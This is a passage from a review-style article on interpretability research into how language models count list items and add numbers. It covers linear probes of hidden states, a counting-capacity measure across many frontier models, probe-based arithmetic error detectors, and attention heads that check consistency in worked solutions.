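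Dai and Fan tested six open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, mixing the item to be counted with other items so that count and length varied independently. Probes could recover both quantities from the hidden state, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the count probe was not simply measuring length. The models gave the right answer only 10% to 48% of the time. The probe's estimate, rounded to a whole number, was right more often than the model's answer in only three of the six models, so being able to recover a count from the hidden states doesn't always mean that they contain a better answer than the one the model gives.

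### A count the output layer does not read

A failure of expression is more plausible for mixed lists, and *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric reason for it. In the main experiments, Qwen3-8B had to say how many cats a passage mentioned. The 4,320 prompts varied the number of cats, the number of similar animals such as dogs, the passage length and the spacing of the mentions. The best probe for the count reached an R² of 0.997. But when the model had to choose among the digits 1 to 9, it was right only 13.7% of the time, little better than the 11% expected from guessing.

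R² was already 0.977 at layer 0, the first layer measured. The model had probably not finished counting at that point, but R² can be high even if it hadn't. Garcia also trained probes on the last token of prompts with counts from 1 to 9, which have a variance of 6.67. At layer 0 their R² was 0.960, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.04 × 6.67 = 0.27 and a typical error of about half a cat. If the errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the estimates round to the right number. Garcia found a similar rate, with 65.6% of answers right when the layer-0 probe's estimate determined the answer. From layer 2 onward, where R² was at least 0.994, all the answers were right.

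Layer 0 therefore gives a rough indication of quantity, and the probe can read the exact count a layer or two later. One layer of attention could produce the rough indication by averaging over the passage, as in the apple example, if it also picked up the passage's length. The probe, trained on hundreds of labelled prompts, would then be doing part of the counting. A high R² in the first layers shows that the information needed to count is available, but it is weaker evidence that the model has computed the count.

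Garcia's explanation for the wrong answers concerns the output layer's table of weights. If *h* is the final hidden state and *r*(*k*) is the row for token *k*, then

logit(*k*) = *h* · *r*(*k*).

If a probe reads the count along a direction *w*, the cosine

cos = *w* · *r* ÷ (|*w*| |*r*|)

measures how far *w* and the row point the same way. At 0 they are perpendicular, and moving the hidden state along *w* leaves the logit unchanged. Between the count directions and the rows for number tokens, the cosine averaged 0.016 in absolute value and never exceeded 0.032 at any layer. Random directions averaged 0.013. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a form that the output layer does not read.

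The directions are also nearly perpendicular when the model counts well. On more natural prompts, such as a description of things seen in a park, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, and the average cosine was 0.015. A count in an early layer does not need to resemble the output rows, because later layers can convert it.

Dai and Fan's experiments support this objection. They used lists short enough for their models to count and moved the final token's hidden state along the direction in which a probe reads the count. In all six models, this left the answer unchanged at nearly every layer, but deleting the directions defined by the output rows of the answer tokens eliminated most of the correct answers. The models used the same directions to copy a number from the prompt or look one up in a short list. Since a count direction with no direct effect on the output is normal in models that count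 correctly, it can't by itself explain why models fail.

### Retraining nine rows

Garcia next retrained only the output rows for the nine digits, which contain 36,864 weights. When the answer had to be a digit, accuracy on the cat passages rose from 13.7% to 60.7%. In free generation, where the model can write anything, accuracy fell from 7.2% to 0%. In a separate run, the retrained model wrote no digit in its first eight tokens, which explains the drop.

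Even the 60.7% result does little to explain what went wrong in the original model. With everything else frozen and only nine answers allowed, picking the digit with the largest *h* · *r*(*k*) is the same as applying a nine-class linear classifier to the final hidden state. Retraining the rows is therefore equivalent to training another probe on that state. The result confirms that the count is partly readable there, as the earlier probes had already indicated.

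Changing the attention weights worked much better. Garcia used LoRA, which trains small additions to existing weights, on the parts of attention that determine which tokens the model copies information from and what information it copies. The additions had 7.67 million trainable weights. Accuracy in free generation averaged 83.1% over five runs that combined the cat passages with letter counting and addition. Runs on the cat passages alone reached 94.5% to 97%.

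Garcia takes this as evidence that the fault was in how attention passes the count to later layers. But in a comparison with one random seed, LoRA on the MLPs alone reached 96.0%, while LoRA on the same parts of attention as before reached 63.5%. Garcia attributes the MLP result to a general gain in capacity, which could also explain the attention result. Training on hundreds of counting problems may give a model a new way to count, so its success after training does not show which part of the old way was broken.

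### Different models, different wrong answers

Different models should make similar counting mistakes if the only causes are long lists and awkward tokens. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,300 prompts to seven open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt asked for the number of items in a bracketed list of 3 to 15. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from other languages or random strings. All seven models counted the random strings more accurately than the common words, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens.

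When a list had an odd number of items, Qwen2.5-32B often gave a nearby even number instead. With common words, it was right on all 20 lists of ten items, 1 of 20 lists of eleven, 15 of 20 lists of twelve and none of the lists of fifteen. Gemma 2 27B also did worse on odd lengths, but Gemma 2 9B gave the same middling number for most longer lists. Most of OLMo 2 32B's wrong answers were one of a few middling numbers. Llama 3.1 70B's errors were mostly undercounts, including 99% of its errors on common words.

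The researchers then trained probes on 520 lists of common words, using the last layer's hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer. The probes were about as accurate on the lists the models got wrong as on the rest.

| Model | Model right | Probe right, among the model's errors | Probe right and model wrong, among all lists | The same share if the two were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
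| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.7% | 86.4% | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4% | 85.1% | 25.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5% | 89.1% | 37.9% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 96.4% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.2% | 93.3% | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 90.2% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 95.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels were right only about 7% of the time, so the true count is readable when the model errs. The fourth column gives the share of lists on which the probe was right and the model wrong, which was two thirds for OLMo. A large share doesn't by itself show that the model had the answer and failed to give it, because a probe that is nearly always right will be right on most of the model's errors whether or not the two are connected. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe was right on 92.3% of lists and the model wrong on 29.6%. If these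 were independent, they would coincide on 0.923 × 0.296 = 27.3% of lists, and the observed figure is 25.2%. Ait Hou and colleagues therefore put no weight on the raw number of such cases.

Cases where the probe is right and the model is wrong are only slightly rarer than they would be if the two made errors independently. If a model took its answer directly from the quantity the probe measures, the two would tend to fail on the same lists, and these cases would be much rarer. Either the models have a good count and make a mistake after that, or the probe measures something the models don't use for their answers.

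List length is an obvious candidate for the second possibility. Common words usually take one token each, so the number of items matches the number of tokens, as it did with the apples. Random strings would break this link, since one list of eleven took 49 tokens, but the accuracies in the table all come from common words. The probe, trained on lists of three to ten items, also failed on longer ones, predicting about 9.9 for every list of eleven to fifteen. This rules out a single direction along which the hidden state moves steadily as the count grows.

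Qwen2.5-32B can assign a high probability to a wrong count even for a list length that a probe usually reads correctly. For one list of eleven items, the researchers supplied the first digit of the answer, "1", and recorded the probabilities for the second. The model gave 0.885 to "2" and 0.111 to "1", making the wrong answer, 12, eight times as likely as the right one. Anyone using the output probability to measure confidence would have trusted the wrong answer. Across all lists of eleven, the probe read the right count 85% of the time. This one case can't show that output probability is useless for finding errors, because 0.885 would still be a warning if the model usually gave 0.99 to its right answers.

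A researcher could also detect errors by comparing the probe's count with the model's answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, this comparison would catch at least 131 of the 154 errors and wrongly flag about 17 of the 366 correct answers. But the comparison happens outside the model, so it is not evidence of a correctness signal in the model.

### Why a repair in one model fails in another

Probe scores, cosines and the logit lens only show correlations, so the case for a failure of expression depends on interventions. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct errors on odd lengths by multiplying the output of one late MLP by −0.5, which reverses its direction and halves its size. In a first trial, this fixed six of eight errors in Qwen2.5-32B. They then chose the best layer on a random half of all such errors and tested it on the other half, repeating this twenty times. The share fixed fell to 20%. It was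 25% in Qwen2.5-14B and 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, for which a trial on eight errors had suggested about 69%.

The Qwen result is causal evidence that a late MLP contributes to some of the errors, but not that the MLP hides an otherwise correct count. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change corrected 84 wrong answers and made 182 correct ones wrong. Adjusting the MLP's strength more gradually improved accuracy on even lengths and reduced it on odd ones, which looks more like changing the model's preference among numbers than restoring a count.

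Gemma seemed a good candidate for the same repair because it makes a similar error on odd lengths, and in both models the logit lens shows the right second digit leading in the middle layers and the wrong one leading near the end. But the lens shows where the leading answer changes without identifying the component responsible, and two models trained separately can reach the same wrong number through different weights. In Gemma, the change may be spread over several layers or come from attention, in which case reversing one MLP would do little.

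The preference for certain numbers also depends on each model's training. Before instruction training, Qwen2.5-32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even list lengths from 10 to 15 than on odd ones, and that training widened the gap to 77 points. Ait Hou and colleagues devised a rule to predict from a model's wrong answers whether the repair would work. For a new model, Mistral Small, the rule predicted almost no effect, but the repair fixed 28% of errors.

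Another intervention did carry over to Gemma. The researchers took the average hidden state for lists of the true length, subtracted the average for lists of the length the model had wrongly given, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. At best, this fixed 33% of errors in Qwen2.5-32B, 43% in Qwen2.5-14B and 28% in Gemma. Because the researchers must know the right answer to do this, the result shows that the output can be changed, not that the model had the right count. A comparable change also reduced Gemma's accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists it had counted correctly.

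Asking Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B to write a numbered list before answering removed nearly all their errors. The last number in the list is the answer, so the model only has to copy it. This would work whether the original problem was representing the count or expressing it, so the improvement cannot show which problem caused the errors.

The best causal evidence that models use an internal count comes from lists they can count. Dai and Fan changed the hidden states at all the item tokens, from a middle layer onward, to match those of a larger or smaller running count. In three of their six models, the answer moved in the same direction as the change, by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the running count. Random changes of the same size generally had little effect or moved the answer the other way. On lists too long for the models to count, the same intervention moved the answer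 by at most 0.1 per item. For wrong answers, the closest thing to causal evidence of a usable count is still the Llama-3.2-3B result on apples, where count and length are the same.

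## Where frontier models lose count

Larger recent models count a list of twenty items almost perfectly. Dai and Fan looked for the length at which models start to fail. They asked 205 models to count rows of identical items, such as "a, a, a". Each scan started with one item and added one at a time, up to a maximum of 3,000. In the scans where wrong answers set a clear limit, the median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. They chose counting because they hypothesize, but have not shown, that the same ability limits how well models handle long tasks in which each step depends on everything before it.

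The models had no access to tools, because a model that can run code could count the row with a single command. The prompt included an instruction to return only one integer, and a program marked an answer correct only if it matched the exact count.

### Measuring counting capacity

A model's first mistake is a poor measure of its limit. Dai and Fan made 296 scans, testing many models both with and without reasoning, the working text a model writes before its answer. In 284 of the scans, the model correctly counted a row longer than the first one it got wrong. They therefore define *counting capacity* as the length beyond which a model no longer gives the exact count most of the time.

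To find it, they assume that a model is right at a rate *p*₁ up to some length and at a lower rate *p*₂ beyond it, with *p*₁ above one half and *p*₂ below. Suppose a cut leaves *n*₁ rows below it, *c*₁ of them counted correctly, and *n*₂ rows above it, *c*₂ of them counted correctly. With *p*₁ = *c*₁/*n*₁ and *p*₂ = *c*₂/*n*₂, the log-likelihood of the record is

ℓ = *c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*n*₁ − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n*₂ − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂).

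The counting capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ.

Suppose a model counts rows of 1 to 20 items. It is right up to 12, except at 7, and wrong from 13 on, except at 15. A cut at 12 gives ℓ = −6.5. A cut at 6, just before the first mistake, gives −9.6, and a cut at 15, the last right answer, gives −7.5. The cut at 12 has the highest ℓ, so the capacity is 12. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if it improves on a single rate for the whole record by more than ln *n*, where *n* is the number of rows. A single rate gives −13.5 here, so the improvement is 7.0, well above ln 20 = 3.0.

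The two rates must fall on either side of one half so that small losses of reliability do not count as a limit. Without this rule, a drop from 100% to 95% accuracy over several hundred rows could produce a cut.

### An abrupt limit

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a capacity of 317. The older Claude Opus 4, with reasoning on, had the highest, at 627. Versions 4 to 4.6 of Claude Opus all scored between 573 and 627, but versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 scored between 109 and 179. Across all developers, the median was 35 for models released in 2023 and 56 for models released in 2026. Over the same period, the amount of text a typical model can accept grew about eightyfold.

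Accuracy collapses over a short range of lengths. The formula would fit a sudden step even to a gradual decline, so the best evidence comes from ten models that Dai and Fan scanned five more times near the limit. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time up to about 313 items and at most 20% of the time by 345. GPT-5 had the same drop between 98 and 107 items. The median drop spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity.

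The limit also depends on how the row is written. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The separator would not affect a general-purpose counter. Even so, when Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 ways of writing the row, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity. Repeated scans of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so small gaps between models mean little.

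### Constant offsets and round numbers

Many wrong answers beyond the limit differ from the true count by a constant amount as the row grows. Apart from small errors of one to five items, the difference is often exactly 100 or 50. Other wrong answers stay at one round number while the true count changes.

Constant offsets suggest that the model is still tracking part of the count. In one scan, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors beyond its limit, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low, as if it had tracked its position within each hundred but missed one hundred. Forty of the 47 wrong answers ended in the right digit, whereas random guessing would get about five right. When Dai and Fan asked for the last digit alone, the model was right on 233 of 240 rows of up to 479 items.

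Gemini 3.7 Flash could have made this mistake while writing out a three-digit number. To check, Dai and Fan asked for the count in words and as separate digits. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors with words and 42 of 58 with separate digits, so the format of the final answer did not cause the mistake. But the model typically wrote about 1,800 tokens of reasoning first, and it may have dropped the hundred there. Gemma 4 26B answered immediately and made a similar but smaller error. Its most common wrong answer was ten too low.

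Repeating the same round number for different counts looks more like guessing. A model that answers 500 for both 440 and 470 items shows no sign of telling them apart, although it may still have a rough idea of the row's size. In the first version of their study, *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan described the whole failure as a collapse into guessing. The constant offsets in the later version show that this description was too broad.

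Some models also keep a good estimate after they lose the exact count. In the first version, a model passed at a given length if its average error was below 5% on rows that varied by up to 20% either way. Always answering with the middle value would be off by about 10% on average. According to the supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, Claude Opus 4 passed up to 2,176 items, more than three times its capacity for exact counts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on this looser test (352) than on the exact one (518), so the two procedures are not strictly comparable.

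### Why reasoning rarely helps

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, using token counts to confirm that the setting had taken effect. The median change in capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. These are some of the pairs:

| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
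| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.5 | 105 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. In 16 pairs, the reasoning model, like DeepSeek V3.2, ran out of tokens before its limit could be determined from wrong answers, so its true capacity may be higher than measured. With four times as many tokens for those models, the median change in capacity rose from zero to one item, but ten of them still had no clear limit.

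Dai and Fan argue that a written note helps only if the model can find the place in the text that the note refers to. After writing "40 so far", a model has to resume at the 41st "a", which looks the same as its neighbours. Models do much better when the text has landmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 had a counting capacity of 89, but it could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another, and apply 320 additions and subtractions in order.

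Distinct items give a model landmarks as it counts. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count up to 20 records scattered through a long text, such as scores for different cities. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points in 12 comparisons. Just before the reasoning text named each record, some attention heads in the two models they examined most closely focused mainly on that record in the original passage. The model could therefore use its list of records so far to find the next one.

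The lack of landmarks may not fully explain the failure. When Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 5 to copy a row of identical items, it copied up to 448 of them exactly, five times its counting capacity. If it could number the items while copying them, it should be able to count that far too. Perhaps adding the numbers makes it lose its place, or perhaps it does not use this method reliably.

Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning texts that led to an incorrect answer or no answer. In 434, the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. In 125, the model wrote out its own list of items and stopped at a round total, and in 96 its list continued past the true end of the row. These models were counting what they had written instead of the row in the prompt, which helps explain why round numbers are common among the wrong answers.

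### Hidden states beyond the limit

Dai and Fan also looked beyond the limit in the six open models described earlier, which answered without reasoning. Below their limits, at least some of these models seem to keep a running total. In one experiment, they replaced the hidden states of a row's last eight items with those from a row of a different length. They left the row's text unchanged except for adding more items at the end. In 10 of 13 tests on GPT-OSS-20B, the answer was the other row's count plus the added items, so the model was not simply measuring the length of the text. Similar tests on two other models succeeded in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases.

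To see what happens to the count beyond the limit, the researchers trained linear probes on the final token of the prompt, much like the count probes in smaller models. The training rows were all short enough for the model to count, and on these a probe's estimate rises by about one per item. The researchers then applied the probes to rows up to 20% longer than the model's limit.

Past a model's limit, the estimate at the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count, by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, it fell in all six, by 0.3 to 1.7 per item.

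The early layers therefore keep some information about the row's size, but the probes could not recover the exact count from any layer. Just beyond the limit, the best rounded estimate was right at most 11% of the time, less often than the model's own answer. On short lists, by contrast, a probe could often recover the right count when the model answered wrongly.

These probes may miss information, because Dai and Fan applied them to longer rows than they were trained on. The probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on shorter lists also failed on longer ones, but probes trained on the full range of lengths succeeded. The early estimate might also reflect prompt length, which grows with every item.

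The falling estimate at the last layer does not explain the wrong answers either. On rows the models could count, moving the final token's hidden state along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Replacing the whole last-layer state with one from another prompt made the answer's first token match the other prompt's answer in every trial. The information that determines the answer at that point therefore lies mostly outside the direction the probe reads.

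### Whether anything warns the user

A user usually sees a plain number whether the count is right or wrong. Dai and Fan found that 8.6% of 45,287 replies were not a single integer. Blank replies were the most common kind, followed by step-by-step counting. Most of the blanks occurred because the model had run out of tokens. Other replies contained computer code, a copy of the row or unrelated text. These replies occurred mostly beyond the models' limits, so an oddly formatted reply is a partial warning that the model has passed its limit.

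The audit has no category for refusals, hedges or approximate answers. Only 21 replies contained text but no readable number, so outright refusals must have been rare. The replies with extra prose or step-by-step counting could include hedges. The prompt also forbade any explanation, which gave the models little chance to express doubt.

Dai and Fan did not measure stated confidence, so their study cannot show whether a model would report less confidence as it approached its limit. Other experiments, discussed later, asked models to forecast their own success.

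Doubt expressed in a model's reasoning does not always reliably indicate whether its answer is wrong. One model with a capacity of 132 gave the correct count for 198 items after abandoning its tally and writing "I'll settle on 198 as my count". Another counted 37 items as 36 and wrote "I've performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count". Dai and Fan chose these examples to illustrate how answers can be disconnected from the reasoning, so the examples do not show how often doubt and error fail to match.

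The length of the reasoning gives some warning. In one model, median token use jumped from 1,400 just below the limit to 21,000 just above it. But across models, most of the extra length came from attempts that never produced a number. When models did answer beyond the limit, the median was about 2,100 tokens for right answers and 2,700 for wrong ones, so length alone would do little to tell them apart.

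Someone with access to the model's output scores might get an earlier warning. In the first version of the study, Gemma 3 27B scored the right count well above the alternatives on short rows, but the gap shrank sharply near the limit. Until the first mistake, the right count is also the model's answer, so an observer could see the gap shrink without knowing the true count. Dai and Fan did not report how far the wrong answer scored above the alternatives, which would be the useful measure beyond the limit.

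Row length alone predicts failure very well. Dai and Fan used accuracies of 96% below the limit and 12% above it in their simulations. With equal numbers of rows on each side, a rule that predicted success below the limit and failure above it would be right 92% of the time. A probe could match this by detecting only length, with no information about whether the model's particular answer was right.

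The test proposed earlier for letter counting holds the true count fixed. It would suit rows near a model's limit, because the same model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the same row. In five scans of GPT-5.2 near its limit, all five outcomes agreed at only 39% of the lengths that every scan included. Researchers would need an open model whose answers varied in the same way. Any difference in its hidden states between right and wrong answers might still reflect which number it had written.

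## Errors in arithmetic

In the counting experiments, researchers trained probes on the true count and compared that count with the model's answer themselves. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) went further in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* and trained detectors to predict whether a model was about to get a sum wrong.

The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters made 3,329 mistakes in 319,972 sums, or about 1%. Each sum added two three-digit numbers and had a total below 1,000. All but one of the wrong answers had a wrong hundreds digit, about two thirds had a wrong tens digit and 16% had a wrong units digit.

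Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the first token of a three-digit answer is the hundreds digit. The model must predict this digit at the equals sign, before it writes the tens and units digits, even though a carry from those columns can change it. Sun and colleagues therefore used a probe to try to read the hundreds digit from the hidden state at the equals sign.

### Reading two digits from one hidden state

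In 347 + 258 = 605, adding the units carries 1 into the tens, which causes another carry into the hundreds. Suppose the model misses both carries and is about to write 595. A probe trained on the model's answers reads the hundreds digit as 5 from the hidden state at the equals sign, while a probe trained on the true sums reads it as 6 from the same state. Because the two digits differ, the detector flags an error before the model writes anything. For 312 + 245, which the model correctly answers with 557, both probes should read 5 and the detector should not flag an error.

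Because errors are rare, the researchers assembled 800 sums, about half of which the model had answered incorrectly. They trained the probes on 70% of the sums and tested them on the rest. In the last few layers, the best probes identified the model's digit about 92% of the time and the true digit more than 90% of the time. Even if the true-digit probe was always right when the model was, it must also have been right on about 80% of the sums the model got wrong. A probe can therefore usually identify the true digit even when the model is about to write a different one.

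The probes had to suit the way the model arranges digits. When Sun and colleagues plotted the hidden states, layer 15 of 26 showed no clear grouping by hundreds digit, but by layer 25 the digits formed clusters around a ring. Their *circular probe* has two lists of weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and computes

θ = atan2(*w*₁ · *h*, *w*₂ · *h*), digit = 10 × θ ÷ 2π.

The two products are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and atan2 gives the point's angle. Each digit covers 36° of the circle. In the example, an angle of 187° from the output probe gives 5.2, which rounds to 5, and 209° from the true-digit probe gives 5.8, which rounds to 6. A circle also puts 9 next to 0, which fits addition because a column returns to 0 after 9.

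An ordinary linear regression, which predicts the digit from one weighted sum, did badly at every layer. A logistic probe, which gives each digit its own weights and picks the highest score, did about as well as the circular probe, and so did the MLP probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. The regression missed information that the other probes recovered because it needs the digits to lie in order along one direction, and digits arranged in a ring do not.

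### Five detectors

Sun and colleagues built five error detectors from these parts. In the early layers all five performed close to chance, and in the later layers most were right more than 90% of the time. The best reached about 95% with zero, one or two solved examples in the prompt. The exact figures for each detector come from a harder test, in which the model reasoned through word problems in ordinary prose and guessing would score 50%.

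| Detector | How it decides | Accuracy on free-form reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate circular probes | Flags an error if the two digits differ | 61% |
| Separate logistic probes | Flags an error if the two digits differ | 68% |
| Separate MLP probes | Flags an error if the two digits differ | 70% |
| Joint circular probe | Learns two angles together and converts their difference into a probability | 69% |
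| Single MLP classifier | Predicts right or wrong directly | 72% |

The three detectors with separate probes are not trained on correctness. As with the count probes, the comparison happens outside the model, so their success is evidence only of an answer signal. The single MLP classifier could be detecting a correctness signal, but it could also have learned to make the comparison itself or to recognize sums that the model often gets wrong.

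A detector that is 95% accurate on a test set where half the answers are wrong will produce less reliable flags in ordinary use, where errors are much rarer. Gemma gets about 100 of every 10,000 such sums wrong. If the detector is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect answers, it flags 95 of those 100 errors, but also 495 of the 9,900 correct answers. Only about one flag in six then marks a real error.

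### Word problems and attempts at correction

Sun and colleagues then used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They kept the problems that need only addition, replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones, and had Gemma write each step as an equation. One problem was to add 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour. Gemma answered 2,745, which is 100 too high.

The researchers collected 685 steps, roughly half of them wrong. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate in the last layers. Detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85% without retraining, so they did not depend on the format of one prompt. The pattern also held for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits and for another model, Phi-3.

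The best detector, the single MLP classifier at layer 25, flagged 200 steps, 178 wrong and 22 right. After each flagged step, the researchers added a remark that it looked suspicious, followed by the same equation up to the equals sign, and let the model finish it again. At best, this corrected 11.8% of the flagged errors, or 21 of 178, and left all 22 right answers unchanged. Telling the model that the step was definitely wrong corrected 9% and made one right answer wrong. The least successful message, an admission of error followed by a promise to compute the sum step by step, corrected 6%.

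This gain is small for a model whose hidden states usually reveal the true digit. But the remark indicates only that something may be wrong. The model then redoes the sum, presumably in much the same way, without the digit that the probe read. Replacing the model's hundreds digit with the one from the true-digit probe would use the probes more directly, but the experiment did not include this.

### Whether hard sums explain the result

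Someone who knows how language models add could predict many of these errors from the question alone. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a simple rule that fits four models' behaviour on addition. To choose each digit, the model uses the digits one column to the right to predict whether there will be a carry, but none beyond that. If those digits add up to 9, they don't determine the carry, because it depends on the next column. The errors occurred where this rule fails, as it does for 347 + 258, whose tens digits add up to 9.

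Gemma's mistakes look similar. A model that misses the carries in 347 + 258 may write 595 instead of 605, getting only the units digit right. This fits the pattern of wrong digits that Sun and colleagues report, although they do not say which sums Gemma got wrong.

The balanced test set makes this explanation a more serious concern. In about 10% of the sums in the study's range, the tens digits add up to 9. If all of Gemma's errors came from this group, a rule that flags every sum in it would catch all the errors and wrongly flag about 9% of the right answers. On a test set where half the answers are wrong, the rule would be about 95% accurate, as good as the best detector, without using any information from inside the model. The real errors may be more scattered, in which case the rule would do worse. Sun and colleagues compared their detectors only with guessing, so we can't tell from their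 results whether this explanation is right.

Using separate probes for the digit the model writes and the correct digit does not avoid the problem. If the model nearly always writes a digit that is one too low on a certain kind of sum, a probe can predict both digits just by recognizing that kind of sum.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the true-digit probe might be doing the addition itself from the two numbers in the question. At layer 5, MLP probes could read each digit of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but they could not yet read the true hundreds digit. If the probe were adding, they argue, it should have succeeded there. They cautiously conclude that the probes "refine partial, noisy information about the result" already present in the hidden states.

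The same observation counts against the simplest forms of the difficulty explanation. If the detectors needed only an obvious property of the question, such as the size of the numbers, they should have worked in the early layers too. But a probe with 560 training examples would probably struggle to learn to add from separate digits. By the later layers, the model may have already computed that the tens digits add up to 9, making that property easy for a probe to read. *The Shape of Addition* used probes to track each column of long sums through the layers of Qwen3-4B. The column's own total, the correct digit and the digit the model wrote all showed the same abrupt rise in readability. The readability of the incoming carry changed more erratically before peaking alongside them. A late detector could therefore be reading a column total and an uncertain carry, which together indicate that a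 sum is at higher risk of error.

Other work on arithmetic shows that a high probe score can mean little. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that 89% of the 1,620 combinations it tested were decodable, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a probe at the end of an equation could decode both inputs perfectly, so a probe that seems to decode the result may be decoding the inputs instead.

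*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) compared a trained model with two baselines, the raw input digits and an untrained network with random weights. Probes could read some properties of a number perfectly from both baselines, such as the remainder when a number written in base 8 is divided by 8. Probes trained on random labels scored no better than chance, so a control task would not have revealed that these properties were readable without training. Properties that combine several digits, such as the leading digit of a computed value, were more readable from the trained model than from the baselines. The hundreds digit of a sum also combines several digits, so it is a better target for a probe than the units digit.

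The most direct challenge is Kabir Singh Grewal's *Decodability Is Not Computation* (2026), which Acharya and colleagues cite for the finding that an input-only baseline can nearly match a hidden-state probe on arithmetic. This weakness may not apply to every arithmetic probe, because a baseline that predicts one property of a sum well may predict the model's errors badly.

A researcher could separate the explanations by holding the pattern of carries fixed. For example, 347 + 258 and 346 + 259 both equal 605 and have the same column totals. If Gemma gets one right and the other wrong, a detector of difficult carries should give both the same score, but a detector that responds to something about the particular computation could score them differently. Until someone tests the five detectors on such pairs, the detectors are best described as good predictors of error, though why they work is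 uncertain.

### Missing a wrong sum in the text

Models can also fail to notice a mistake in a solution they are given, even when they can do the sum themselves. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions. In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution contains an equation and a final sentence with the total. The model then had to complete a statement about whether the reasoning was valid or invalid.

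The researchers put the mistake in the equation (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples), in the final sentence (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples), or in both (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples). They call the last kind a *consistent error*. A model scored a point only if it rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct solution to the same problem.

| Model | Error in the equation only | Error in the final sentence only | Same error in both |
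|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

A model that flipped a coin for each solution would score 25%. Three of the models scored lower than that on consistent errors, and Qwen2.5-1.5B strongly tended to call the wrong solutions valid. Yet all four models always gave the right result when they had to complete the equation themselves.

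Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how the models reach their verdicts using edge attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching that estimates how much each connection between components affects the output. Between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on any one wording of the problem. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the final sentence. The connections for the two kinds of single error overlapped heavily, so the models seem to use one check for both.

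Attention heads that compare digits, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call *consistency heads*, are central to this check. In layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, one head links each digit of the final number to the corresponding digit of the equation's result. All the numbers in the experiment lie between 10 and 19, so the first digits always match. When the equation has 16 and the final sentence has 13, attention is high between the two 1s and low between the 6 and the 3. Attention is high for both digits when both numbers are 16 and when both are 13, so the pattern doesn't depend on which is the correct answer to 5 + 8.

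In a causal test, the researchers took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads (six in Qwen2.5-1.5B) from prompts with an error only in the equation, made them about three times as strong, and copied them into prompts with a consistent error. All four models then did much better on consistent errors. This is good evidence that the heads control the verdict, but the models had not become better at checking sums, since the copied patterns indicated a mismatch between two numbers that matched.

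### Where the model computes the sum

A correct check would need the model's own result for 5 + 8, but the models compute it too late. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the connections used for the addition itself and found most of them in the higher layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe could read the correct result only in those layers, while the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so these heads can't use a result computed near the top.

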